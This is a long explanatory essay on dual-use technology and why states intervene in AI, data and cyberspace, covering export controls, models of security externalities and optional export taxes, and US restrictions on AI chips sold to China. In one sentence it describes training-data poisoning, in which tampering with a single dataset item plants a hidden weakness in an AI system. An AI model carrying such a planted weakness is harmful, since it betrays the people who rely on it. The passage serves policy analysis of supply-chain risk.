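# Weaponisable dual-use technology: why states intervene in AI, data and cyberspace, and how technological wars might be limited

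## Dual-use technology and the ways governments control it

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, and it includes some very ordinary goods. Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, point out that rare-earth magnets from Chengdu go into both the radar of the American F-35 fighter and Tesla car seats, and that computer-controlled machine tools cut parts for both Russia's Iskander missiles and golf clubs. Artificial intelligence, commercial data and computer networks are also dual-use. Private firms build most of these for civilian customers, and armed forces and intelligence services then find their own uses for them. This gives governments a reason to restrict such technologies, subsidise them or take control of the firms behind them, though how far governments should go is disputed.

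Legal definitions of dual use agree on core cases but differ on borderline ones. The best known comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export rules. It covers goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses, including items that help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It excludes software that is "generally available to the public". *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says it is unclear how such an exclusion would apply to a general-purpose AI model.

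Military use is also a matter of degree. Alekseev and Lin score goods between zero and one by the share of sales that reaches the armed forces, directly or inside other products, and give more weight to goods that buyers cannot easily replace. This score matches officials' lists of dual-use goods much more closely (an R² of 0.85) than the plain share of sales to the military does (0.35). Officials seem to consider much more than who buys a good directly. Most of the goods they list are parts, machines and chemicals used to make other products. The European Union's list has doubled in scope over two decades.

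### Two meanings of weaponisation

Weaponisation originally meant turning a technology into a means of harm, as when a soldier hangs a grenade under a camera drone. The term now also covers a state exploiting other countries' dependence on a technology, even if that technology stays entirely civilian.

The standard account of the newer sense comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), who named it "weaponized interdependence". The networks that carry money, data and goods around the world tend to develop a few hubs through which much of the traffic passes. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what goes through it or shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect respectively. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain or network with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off. Drezner (2020),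 in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, makes the more general point that a position in the network becomes a bargaining advantage.

Farrell and Newman argued against an older liberal view that mutual dependence makes coercion less useful. They compared financial messaging, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions, with the internet. The United States and its allies could use financial messaging both to gather information and to expel a target. On the internet, Washington could oblige companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they exclude another state. A government at the centre of a network therefore has little leverage unless its own law lets it command the firms there.

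### From civilian product to weapon

Conversion in the older sense can be quick and cheap. Ukrainian forces, for example, have fitted grenades to some consumer drones made by the Chinese company DJI. In April 2022 DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, telling Fortune (2022) that it wanted to help ensure that no one used its drones in combat. A year later Greenwood, a researcher who had examined more than 1,000 cases of drone use in the war, told NPR (2023) that she could identify the model in about half of them, and that more than half of those were DJI consumer drones. DJI told NPR that its products were reaching both countries from places where anyone could buy them off the shelf.

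Militaries now use commercial AI models too. In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said under oath that the US military was using Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in its targeting programme, Project Maven, which had first run on Anthropic's Claude. According to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), Stanley credited Maven's software with enabling US forces to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. That figure covers Maven as a whole and does not show how much a language model contributed. Stanley's statement also supported a legal brief defending the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre, so the government had a motive to stress Grok's military value. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked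 adversary had also used Claude to try to target US naval forces.

Putting commercial data to military use may require only buying it. Phone apps collect their users' locations and sell them to brokers, who combine and resell them, mostly for advertising (Satter, 2026, *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*). Each phone has an advertising identifier, a number that links its successive positions, so a buyer can pick out phones that are at a military base overnight and track them elsewhere. In a 2016 demonstration, a US contractor traced phones from special-operations bases in the United States to a disused cement factory in Syria, reportedly a staging area for American and allied forces. US Senator Wyden and colleagues from both parties describe that case in a letter to the Pentagon (Wyden, 2026). They attach a reply from US Central Command, which runs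 American operations in the Middle East, saying it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data to target or surveil its personnel. The command did not name a country or link the data to a particular attack. According to Lawfare, a national-security publication, the buyer is probably Iran.

In cyberspace, knowledge of software flaws is dual-use. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, exploited several flaws in Microsoft Windows that Microsoft did not yet know about. It spread from computer to computer until it reached the Siemens equipment that ran the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. There it altered the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Analysts estimate that around 1,000 centrifuges were lost. Most attribute the operation to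 the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. Windows and the Siemens controllers were ordinary commercial products, and the same knowledge of the Windows flaws that made the sabotage possible would have allowed Microsoft to repair them.

### The tools of protective intervention

Protective intervention is state action to keep a technology from rivals, secure a country's own supply of it, or defend the country against a rival's use of it. Governments have seven main tools for this.

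| Tool | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Requires a licence before an item, piece of software or service may go to certain countries or users | US controls since October 2022 on advanced AI chips for China (Centre for Future Generations) |
| Investment screening | Reviews foreign purchases of domestic firms and can block them | In 2018 the US president stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the chip designer Qualcomm |
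| Ban on a foreign vendor | Keeps a supplier's products out of the country or its networks | In 2020 Britain told phone operators to strip Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027 |
| Limit on data transfers | Stops firms from sending or selling certain data abroad | A US rule of 2025 restricts bulk sales of Americans' sensitive data, precise location included, to buyers linked to China, Russia, Iran and some other states |
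| Subsidy | Pays firms to produce at home or in friendly territory | The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $39 billion to support domestic chip manufacturing |
| Procurement condition | Buys only from firms that accept its terms | In February 2026 the US government ended its contracts with Anthropic, which had refused to allow fully automated strikes or mass surveillance of Americans (The Express Tribune) |
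| Direct order | Commands a firm to act, or overrules its managers | In 2025 the Dutch economics minister took the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker |

A government can use several of these measures against the same company. Farrell notes that the United States has blocked Huawei from the American market. It has also used export controls to limit the company's access to American chips and software. The vendor ban guards against what Huawei's equipment might do inside American networks. The export controls exploit Huawei's dependence on American suppliers, which is weaponisation in the newer sense.

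### Controls before 2000

In 1076 the court of Song China banned exports of saltpetre and sulphur, two ingredients of gunpowder, to the neighbouring states of Liao and Western Xia to protect its military advantage. Alekseev and Lin describe both this ban and an early subsidy, Britain's Naval Stores Act of 1721, which encouraged timber production in the North American colonies for the navy. The cheap timber also set off a boom in London furniture making that Parliament had not planned.

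The first lasting international system of export controls began during the Cold War. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on trade with the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed on common lists of arms, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. Each government was responsible for enforcement, which sometimes failed. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling equipment that, in the view of US officials, helped its navy make quieter submarine propellers.

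Alekseev and Lin estimate that in 1990 countries in the same bloc traded dual-use goods with each other as if that trade received a 40 per cent subsidy. This advantage shrank over the next three decades, until the war in Ukraine reversed about half of the decline. CoCom closed in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, admitted Russia and gave no member a veto over another's exports.

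In the 1990s a dispute over encryption exposed the limits of export controls designed for physical goods. Encryption scrambles a message so that only the holder of a key can read it. Until 1996 US law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies could export only weakened versions, so Netscape shipped one browser for Americans and a less secure one for everybody else. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Supporters meanwhile printed the program's source code as a book, since export law did not treat books as munitions, and readers overseas scanned it into their computers. Software firms complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors, and civil-liberties groups fought the rules in court. The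 US government lifted most of the rules in January 2000.

### When private firms took the lead

Encryption was an early sign that technology no longer passed mainly from the armed forces to civilian life, as it had tended to for much of the Cold War. The US Department of Defense designed the satellite navigation system GPS for its own purposes, and commercial aviation adopted it later, according to the research institute ORF Middle East. The federal government's share of US research and development funding fell from about two-thirds in the mid-1960s to about a fifth in the early 2020s, by the National Science Foundation's count.

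*The challenges of regulating dual-use technologies in arms control*, an explainer from the Bavarian research institute bidt, observes that the leading AI developers now include large technology groups and start-ups as well as traditional arms makers. Privacy International's *How Data Drives the Militarisation of Tech* traces how some of these companies reached the military market. They learned to analyse personal data for advertising and also built cloud services, to which governments moved their records. They are now keen to sell AI tools to armed forces. Privacy International campaigns against this trend, but its description of the business fits the Maven case well.

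Governments decide who may have the weapons they commission, but when they discover a military use for a commercial product, such as DJI's drones, customers all over the world already own it. The makers can also refuse to cooperate, as Anthropic did, losing its contracts. More than 600 Google employees demanded that their company keep its AI out of classified military work. The US government could not replace Claude immediately, and acknowledged in March 2026 that its forces were still using it in the war with Iran. Any restriction now also affects a civilian market many times larger than the military one. bidt therefore doubts that the usual instruments of arms control, such as numerical ceilings and bans on particular weapons, can work here, because few governments could or would want to forbid the underlying technology.

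Supply has also shifted between countries. Alekseev and Lin weight exports by their military usefulness and put China's share of the world total at 17 per cent, equal to the combined shares of the United States (9 per cent) and Germany (8 per cent). In CoCom's day, its members made most of the goods they restricted. Today each large power buys militarily useful goods from its rivals, so each can withhold supplies from the others but would be harmed if they did the same.

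### Technological war and four views of intervention

"Technological war" can mean a conflict that states wage by denying technology to a rival, as the United States has tried to do to China with advanced chips. It can also mean a conflict that they fight with the technology itself, as at Natanz or over Iran. The two are connected because governments usually justify denial as a way to be safer, or stronger, if fighting comes. There are roughly four views on whether denial makes fighting less likely.

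Supporters of protective intervention argue that private buyers and sellers leave the danger to national security out of their prices (economists call this a security externality), so only the state can correct for it. Critics accept some controls but think governments now restrict too much and unduly harm trade, research and their own industries. Others fear an arms race, because a rival cannot easily tell protection from preparation for attack and will respond in kind, a problem known in international relations as the security dilemma. Advocates of agreed rules believe rival states could jointly limit the most dangerous uses while still competing.

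Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for controls is much weaker if rivals eventually get the technology anyway, and the fear of an arms race is exaggerated if one state's controls do not in practice provoke another's. Agreed rules are of little use unless each side can check that the other is following them, which is harder for software than for missiles.

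## The case for intervention: private sellers do not bear the military risk

Supporters of protective intervention argue that the price of a sale leaves out the military spending it may force on the seller's country. Suppose an American firm sells a machine tool to a Chinese factory that makes parts for both carmakers and the navy. The firm earns a profit, and the factory gets a tool worth more to it than the money. Neither pays for the extra ships and missiles that the United States may have to buy once the Chinese navy is stronger. This unpriced cost is called a security externality, a term that *New economic statecraft and global technology conflicts* (Aggarwal and Reddie, 2025) traces to the political scientists Gowa and Mansfield in 1993.

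A firm that doesn't bear the military risk created by its sales will sell too much to a rival state, just as a factory that doesn't bear the harm caused by its smoke will emit too much. Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm, called a Pigouvian tax. A ban is a blunter way to address the same problem.

Even careful, patriotic firms have a financial reason to accept orders that carry a military risk. A supplier that refuses such an order bears the whole loss of the sale, while everyone else in the country shares the benefit, and a less scrupulous competitor might fill the order anyway. Only a government can restrict all the sellers under its jurisdiction, although it cannot restrict sellers abroad.

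Purchases can carry a security externality too. A phone company that buys the cheapest foreign equipment keeps the savings, while the whole country runs the risk that the supplier's government will cut off spare parts or listen in. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that lopsided trade gives the less dependent country a way to coerce the other.

*Computer Chips vs. Potato Chips* (2022), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, bases a forthright policy case on this risk. The title comes from a remark attributed to Michael Boskin, the White House's chief economist in 1992, who asked what difference it made which kind of chip the country produced. ITIF replies that Americans can live without potato chips, but if China came to dominate semiconductors, it could withhold them to get its way, and in a war it could cripple both the American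 economy and weapons production. ITIF would leave most industries to the market and does not want self-sufficiency even in the strategic ones. It calls an industry strategic if lost production would be slow and technically difficult to restore. This test is broad, and ITIF's unranked list of strategic industries runs from AI and quantum computing to machine tools and shipbuilding.

### What makes a technology strategic

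Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a narrower test, which they sum up in a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the gap between what firms or individual armed services would do on their own and what would be best for the country. Nationalisation is the extent to which the effects of that gap fall more on one nation than on its rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

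The formula multiplies the three factors because an asset that scores zero on any of them does not need national leaders' attention. Wheat is important, but its many suppliers make a cut-off unlikely. Publications in basic science bring large benefits that researchers cannot charge for, but rivals can read them too. Ding and Dafoe put no units on the factors, so the formula works as a checklist and cannot be used to decide close cases.

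Some weapons score low on this test. American infantry platoons depend on the M240 machine gun, but most countries can make or buy one easily, so a government gains little by treating it as strategic. Ding and Dafoe judge various missiles and small arms the same way. Nuclear weapons can also score low, because governments may already manage them so closely that markets and individual services have little room for error. The score therefore measures how much extra attention an asset needs rather than how dangerous it is, so a low score does not justify selling a weapon to an enemy.

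Ding and Dafoe then describe three common forms of externality, which they call strategic logics. The cumulative logic applies where high start-up costs, or experience gained only through production, let early leaders extend their lead. In aircraft engines, their example, research is so expensive and the learning curve so steep that China's defence firms still trailed the leading producers despite government support. Private investors will put too little into such an industry, and a country that falls behind will struggle to catch up.

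The infrastructure logic applies to technologies whose benefits spread far beyond their makers. Between 1850 and 1890, American railways let workers move to new jobs, factories produce on a larger scale and farmers send perishable food to distant cities, but the railway companies could not charge for all of these benefits. Armed services can neglect wider benefits, as firms do. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but did not tell the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected incoming British bombers, but no fighters were sent to intercept them.

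The dependency logic applies when an essential input has few suppliers and few substitutes. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. Britain exploited this dependency during the war by cutting off the supply with a naval blockade. Germany escaped it by developing synthetic nitrogen, without which it might have lost much earlier.

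These logics can conflict. When Churchill considered converting the Royal Navy from coal to oil, he had to weigh faster, longer-range ships against the loss of a secure fuel, since Britain had plenty of coal but would have to import oil from distant countries.

### AI, data and network equipment

All three logics apply to AI, but Ding and Dafoe consider infrastructure the most important. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed industry only as factories adopted it and inventors added complementary machines. Writing before chatbots came into general use, they expected AI to take decades to spread. On this view, a government should focus on helping its own economy and armed forces adopt the technology. They observe that policymakers have instead concentrated on dependency, especially on chips.

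How long a military lead in AI lasts depends on the application. Image recognition for reconnaissance builds directly on open civilian research, so a leader cannot easily keep it from others. An autonomous weapon that combines AI with many other complex systems is harder to copy, so the argument that early advantages accumulate is stronger there.

Chip-making equipment shows how hard it can be to choose a policy. American firms held around half of the world market when Ding and Dafoe wrote, so Washington could exploit China's dependence by restricting sales. But advantages in this industry are cumulative, and its leaders stay ahead partly by selling as much as possible. Restrictions could shift revenue, and eventually the lead, to European and Japanese competitors.

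Data also has a cumulative side, because a large platform attracts users, whose data improves its models, which attract more users. Ding and Dafoe also sketch a "poisoned-chalice" logic, in which an adversary tampers with something early in the supply chain. For example, changing a single item in a training dataset can plant a hidden weakness in the AI system that learns from it. Buyers of network equipment worry about tampering too. Analysts often class telecommunications as another cumulative industry, so a country that lets its own suppliers disappear may have trouble replacing them. The sale of soldiers' location data is a simpler case, because the broker earns a fee for data that puts the troops in danger.

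Governments sometimes intervene for reasons that do not justify it. Aggarwal and Reddie cite Kennedy and Lim (2018), who argue that a dominant state intervenes when a rising state's technology threatens its military edge or the international order it leads. This may describe American policy towards China well, but protecting a state's primacy does not necessarily correct a market failure.

Ding and Dafoe warn against supporting an asset merely because it is strategic. Governments overspend, firms lobby for favours, and public money can crowd out private investment. American officials made several bad choices during the technological rivalry with Japan in the 1980s. Their theory establishes that markets can fail to protect national security, but not that governments will do better.

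### How networks create dependence

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a whole network can come to depend on a few hubs without anyone intending it. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections. Banks, for example, join the messaging system that other banks use, because its value to each member grows with the membership. The central firms also see more traffic and learn more from it, which makes them still more attractive. Leaving an established hub is hard, because a bank gains little by moving to a rival system unless many others move at the same time.

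Governments saw the strategic value of such hubs long before the internet. Before the First World War, Britain was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance. According to the historian Harold James, this gave British planners a unique view of where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt their flow.

The United States greatly expanded its internet surveillance after the attacks of September 2001. Under a programme called PRISM, it could compel technology companies to hand over records on foreigners. It also collected data in bulk through telecommunications companies such as AT&T, whose cables also carried other companies' traffic. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called this "a home game for us". European governments spied too, but they had fewer hubs in their own territory and relied heavily on what the United States chose to share.

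Supporters of intervention can cite this as a reason to act early. A government that waits until a rival's company has become the hub will find its own firms and citizens locked in. Part of the case for keeping suspect suppliers out of a new phone network is that removing them later means replacing equipment that everyone already uses. Americans suspected the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE partly because they feared that weaknesses built into the companies' equipment would help China spy.

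The theory does not apply to every market. The oil market, for example, has so many sellers that there is no single point of control. The European Union had influence over SWIFT, the Belgian-based financial messaging service, but its financial regulation was so fragmented that it could not use that influence without unanimous agreement among its members. Countries with fewer ties to the world economy are also less exposed.

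Using a hub as a weapon gives others a reason to leave it. Farrell and Newman argue that states stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the disadvantages, and that coercion adds to the disadvantages. After Washington cut ZTE off from its American suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. After Western politicians talked of expelling Russia from SWIFT in 2014, Putin said that countries were setting up alternative payment systems and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". European officials began looking for ways to finance trade outside the American system when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018.

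Farrell and Newman consider the allies' reaction the most serious for Washington. Western European states already control some important hubs or could plausibly build alternatives, so their departure would do more damage than that of Russia or China. A hub is therefore worth most to a state that uses it sparingly. The same reasoning causes intervention to spread, because each government that seeks independence is guarding against measures another government took to protect itself.

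### The optimal tax on a dual-use export

Alekseev and Lin try to work out how much trade a government should give up, using a model of two countries whose armed forces compete. In each country, households and the defence department buy both domestic and foreign goods, so some of what one country exports ends up with the other's military. A country's welfare is the sum of its people's consumption and its security, and security depends on the ratio of its own forces to its rival's. The two governments choose their taxes and military budgets at the same time.

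Each government spends on defence until another dollar would do as much good left with taxpayers. Security depends on the ratio between the two forces, so raising the cost of the rival's arms by one per cent helps a government as much as cutting the cost of its own by one per cent. Given the spending rule, that benefit is worth one per cent of its military budget.

An export tax raises revenue from foreign buyers and also makes the foreign military pay more. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax satisfies

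(τ − 1) / τ = −[1 + (H / F) × S] / (ε − 1)

τ is the price including the tax divided by the price without it, so a τ of 1.67 means a tax of 67 per cent. H and F are home and foreign military spending, and S is the share of the exported good's foreign sales that goes to the foreign military. The elasticity ε, which is normally negative, is the percentage change in buyers' spending on the good, tax included, when τ rises by one per cent.

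A hypothetical example shows where the bracket comes from. Suppose the home country spends $900 billion a year on its forces and the rival spends $300 billion, a ratio of 3. Home firms sell the rival $10 billion of a certain chip, and $2 billion of that goes to its military, a share of 0.2. Before buyers react, a one per cent tax raises $100 million and costs the rival's military $20 million, or one part in 15,000 of its budget. To the home country, that loss is worth the same fraction of its own budget, or $60 million. Each dollar of revenue therefore brings 60 cents' worth of security, and the bracket equals 1.6.

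With an elasticity of −3, the denominator is −4. The right-hand side is then 1.6 divided by 4, or 0.4, so τ is 1.67 and the best tax is 67 per cent. If the foreign military bought none of the chips, the bracket would equal 1 and the best tax would be 33 per cent.

The remaining 33 per cent is the mark-up a monopolist would charge and has nothing to do with security. A country that supplies a good with few substitutes can charge it to profit at foreigners' expense. A government could therefore justify only about half of the 67 per cent on security grounds.

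The tax falls quickly when buyers can find substitutes:

| Elasticity of foreign spending | Best tax with no military sales | Best tax with a military share of 0.2 and a spending ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (few substitutes) | 100% | 400% |
| −3 | 33% | 67% |
| −9 (many substitutes) | 11% | 19% |

A high export tax mostly drives customers, including the rival's forces, to other sellers when substitutes are plentiful, but when substitutes are scarce the best tax can be so high that it amounts to a ban. Alekseev and Lin regard a ban as a second-best choice for governments that cannot set a precise tax. The US government cannot set one because the constitution forbids taxes on exports.

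Exported parts often return to the exporting country inside finished products, which complicates the calculation. In Alekseev and Lin's example, of every dollar of American chips sold to China, roughly 20 cents' worth reaches the Chinese military and 10 cents' worth returns to the United States inside electronics, so American shoppers pay part of any export tax. The fuller formula multiplies the 20 cents by the spending ratio and subtracts the 10 cents. At a ratio of 3, with the same elasticity of −3 and no other taxes, the best tax drops from 67 to 60 per cent.

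If the home country spent less than half as much as its rival on defence, the subtraction would come out negative, implying that it should tax chips less than a monopolist would. A small country facing a powerful neighbour might well think it should tax them more. Alekseev and Lin get the lower tax because they infer how much a country values security from its own military budget, which is small for a small country however threatened it feels.

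### Which goods governments restrict

The formulas suggest that officials should worry most about goods that a foreign military uses in large amounts, directly or inside other products, and cannot easily replace. Alekseev and Lin built their military-use score on this principle, using American defence contracts and data on which industries buy from which. The score matches officials' lists better than military sales alone do. About half of the improvement comes from following goods through the supply chain, and the rest from allowing for substitutes. The match is close for averages across groups of goods, but a good at the very top of the ranking has only about a 50 per cent chance of being on the EU's list, compared with 5 per cent for one at the bottom.

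Semiconductors have a lower military-use score than their political prominence would suggest. The European Commission puts them in the top tier of its list of goods critical on the battlefield, above radio electronics, but radio electronics score higher on military use. Armies can stockpile chips and often make do with civilian versions. Alekseev and Lin add that advanced AI chips may still be a chokepoint for innovation, which their score does not measure.

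The customs categories that the EU links to dual-use goods covered 25 per cent of world trade in 2007 and 45 per cent in 2023. The share rose most sharply in 2015 and 2022, after Russia's two attacks on Ukraine. A category can qualify because some of its items might have a military use, so most of the trade in it may be civilian.

Some of the goods added to the list in 2022 were fairly ordinary, including air conditioners and refrigerators, and the average military-use score of listed goods fell from 66.3 to 63.1 per cent. Alekseev and Lin see this as consistent with their theory, since a more dangerous world justifies restricting goods with a weaker military connection. One would also expect this pattern if officials had become overcautious, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

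### A simulated contest between the United States and China

To estimate the overall stakes, Alekseev and Lin fitted a larger version of the model to a potential conflict between the United States and China, with the rest of the world as a bystander. They assumed that military strength brings diminishing returns, which they estimated from how Western military spending had followed Eastern bloc spending since 1950. On their estimate, a country with four times its rival's forces would have odds of winning of only about two to one.

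Alekseev and Lin then calculated how much each government must value victory for its 2018 military budget to make sense. They call this value the conflict prize, and for the United States it was 250 per cent of annual GDP. It is not a forecast of what a war would gain or cost. The estimate depends heavily on how one counts existing weapons. If a country already has a large stockpile, another year's spending adds proportionately little, so a government that spends anyway must care a lot about winning. The prize is 36 per cent of GDP if stockpiles are left out, about 180 per cent if only American stockpiles are counted, and 250 per cent if allies' stockpiles are included too. Alekseev and Lin chose the last figure partly because the security environment had worsened since 2018. Because the estimate varies sevenfold with these choices, it can show that the stake is large but not how large. Waste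 or lobbying that inflated the budget would also raise the estimate.

Trade policy had modest effects. When the United States alone taxed exports to China, its military position relative to China improved by 1.7 per cent. China gained 2.1 per cent from taxing its exports to the United States. If American allies joined in, however, the American policy had three times the effect of the Chinese one. Reshipping through third countries cut the effects of export taxes by more than half, while running down weapons stockpiles doubled them. The case for controls therefore depends heavily on cooperation with allies and on enforcement.

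Even these figures assume that the target country does not raise taxes to protect its military budget. When Alekseev and Lin let it raise taxes, the effect on the military balance shrank to about 0.3 per cent, and the target's households bore more of the burden. An authoritarian government willing to impose that burden could keep its forces almost intact.

Industrial policy that moved domestic resources from export industries to the defence sector shifted the military balance by 11 per cent, about five times as much as trade policy, with little effect on relative consumption. The effect was larger because countries make most of their military equipment at home, so helping domestic producers reaches far more of the defence industry than taxing trade does. The model thus supports export restrictions in principle but gives subsidies a larger role.

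### The assumptions behind the result

Alekseev and Lin assume that governments maximise national welfare and can set a separate tax for each good. In practice, officials have to guess how much of a product the foreign military uses and how easily it could find a substitute, and producers have an interest in influencing the guess. The model is also static and leaves out innovation and the spread of knowledge, which matter greatly for AI. A restriction that drives a rival to develop its own chips, or that deprives American firms of money for research, would therefore look better in the model than in reality.

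The best policy also depends on how the rival reacts. In the basic model, each government takes the other's military spending as given. Alekseev and Lin consider another version in which governments set trade policy first and military budgets afterwards. If the rival responds to higher prices by cutting its military budget, export taxes should be higher than in the basic model, and the home government should also subsidise its own military goods. If the rival responds by spending more, the security part of the export tax shrinks and the argument for those subsidies disappears.

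The model's most important assumption for the wider debate is that the probability of conflict is fixed, so restrictions can improve a country's chances in a war but cannot make war more or less likely. If a ban on chip sales made China's leaders more willing to fight over Taiwan, where many of the most advanced chips are made, the ban would still count as a gain in the model.

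## Intervention in AI: chips, models and the firms that build them

The United States has used the case for protection to justify measures covering the chips that train and run AI models, two particular models, and the company that built them. Most of these measures rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the act is meant to stop exports that would make a "significant contribution" to another country's military strength. The word "significant" leaves officials a lot of discretion. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules and grants the licences.

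### Controls on AI chips since 2018

American officials worry even about civilian buyers in China because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which Beijing seeks to put commercial advances in chips and AI to military use. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the American software company Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales of chip-design tools to a military buyer, China's National University of Defense Technology, between 2015 and 2021. BIS had blacklisted the university in 2015 for supporting supercomputing programmes and related nuclear activities.

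The first Trump administration mostly restricted named companies. It put Huawei on the Entity List, so exporters needed a licence to sell it controlled goods. In 2020 BIS extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology or equipment. But companies can restructure to get around a list of names. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and because BIS did not list Honor, Honor could work with American suppliers again.

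In October 2022 the Biden administration began restricting sales of AI chips to China based on the chips' technical performance, regardless of the buyer. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, responded to each new limit by designing a chip that fell just below it.

| Date | US measure | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence required for the most powerful AI chips and some chip-making equipment | Nvidia replaces the A100 and H100 with the slower A800 and H800 |
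| 2023 | New limits based on total processing performance and performance density | The A800 and H800 need licences too, and Nvidia announces the H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use | Chinese firms find it harder to make their own AI chips |
| Spring 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Nvidia has to apply for permission to sell it |
| August 2025 | H20 approved if the government receives 15 per cent of the proceeds | Chinese officials raise security concerns about the chip |
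| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing for the more powerful H200 | First deliveries follow in August |

The difference between a chip barred from export to China and one that was allowed could be small. For the A800 and H800, Nvidia cut the speed at which the chips exchange data with each other from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later used the H800 for its language model. The H20 has fewer processing cores but plenty of fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

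In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much wider measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. The United States and 18 partner countries would have been exempt from licensing. Most other countries would have faced caps on the total computing power they could buy, while licence applications for China, Russia and North Korea would have faced a presumption of refusal. The rule would also have restricted Chinese access to cloud computing and to the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed American models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

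### The H200 arrangement

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, then its second-best AI chip, if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. This charge is roughly a tax on a security externality. Because the Constitution bans export taxes, the administration collects the money as a tariff on imports.

TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia sends them to the United States, where an independent laboratory checks that they do not exceed the permitted performance. The government charges the 25 per cent tariff when they arrive, and Nvidia can then ship them to China. The 2018 act authorises the licence, and the tariff falls under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security.

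The Congressional Research Service doubts that all of this is lawful. The tariff exempts many, perhaps all, chips imported for use in the United States, so it looks more like a fee for selling to China than a way to reduce imports. The 2018 act prohibits fees "in connection with" an export licence. A court might also decide that the tariff, despite its name, is an unconstitutional export tax. Defenders can reply that some chips for domestic use might still be subject to the tariff, and that chips made in America and sold to China would not be. The courts may never have to decide, because the companies with the clearest standing to sue want the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in January 2026, but they asked only to see company records.

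A Commerce Department official told Congress in February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Washington eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

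By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. It began admitting deliveries case by case in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. In November around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then announced that shipments had stopped, without saying why or for how long. The licensing policy remains in force, but Nvidia has no plans to use it.

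### Renting chips abroad

While US officials argued over which chips could go to China, Chinese companies could rent better ones abroad. Export controls apply when someone sends goods, software or technical know-how to another country or user. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these, because the chips stay in the data centre while the customer sends in data and gets results back.

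BIS accepted this reasoning in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did clarify in May guidance that chips for a company headquartered in China need a licence wherever they are going. A Chinese firm building its own data centre in Malaysia therefore needed a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian operator without one.

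The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the military uses it fears, including better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, cyberattacks and "weaponized disinformation". The document refers throughout to "super intelligence" chips because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use.

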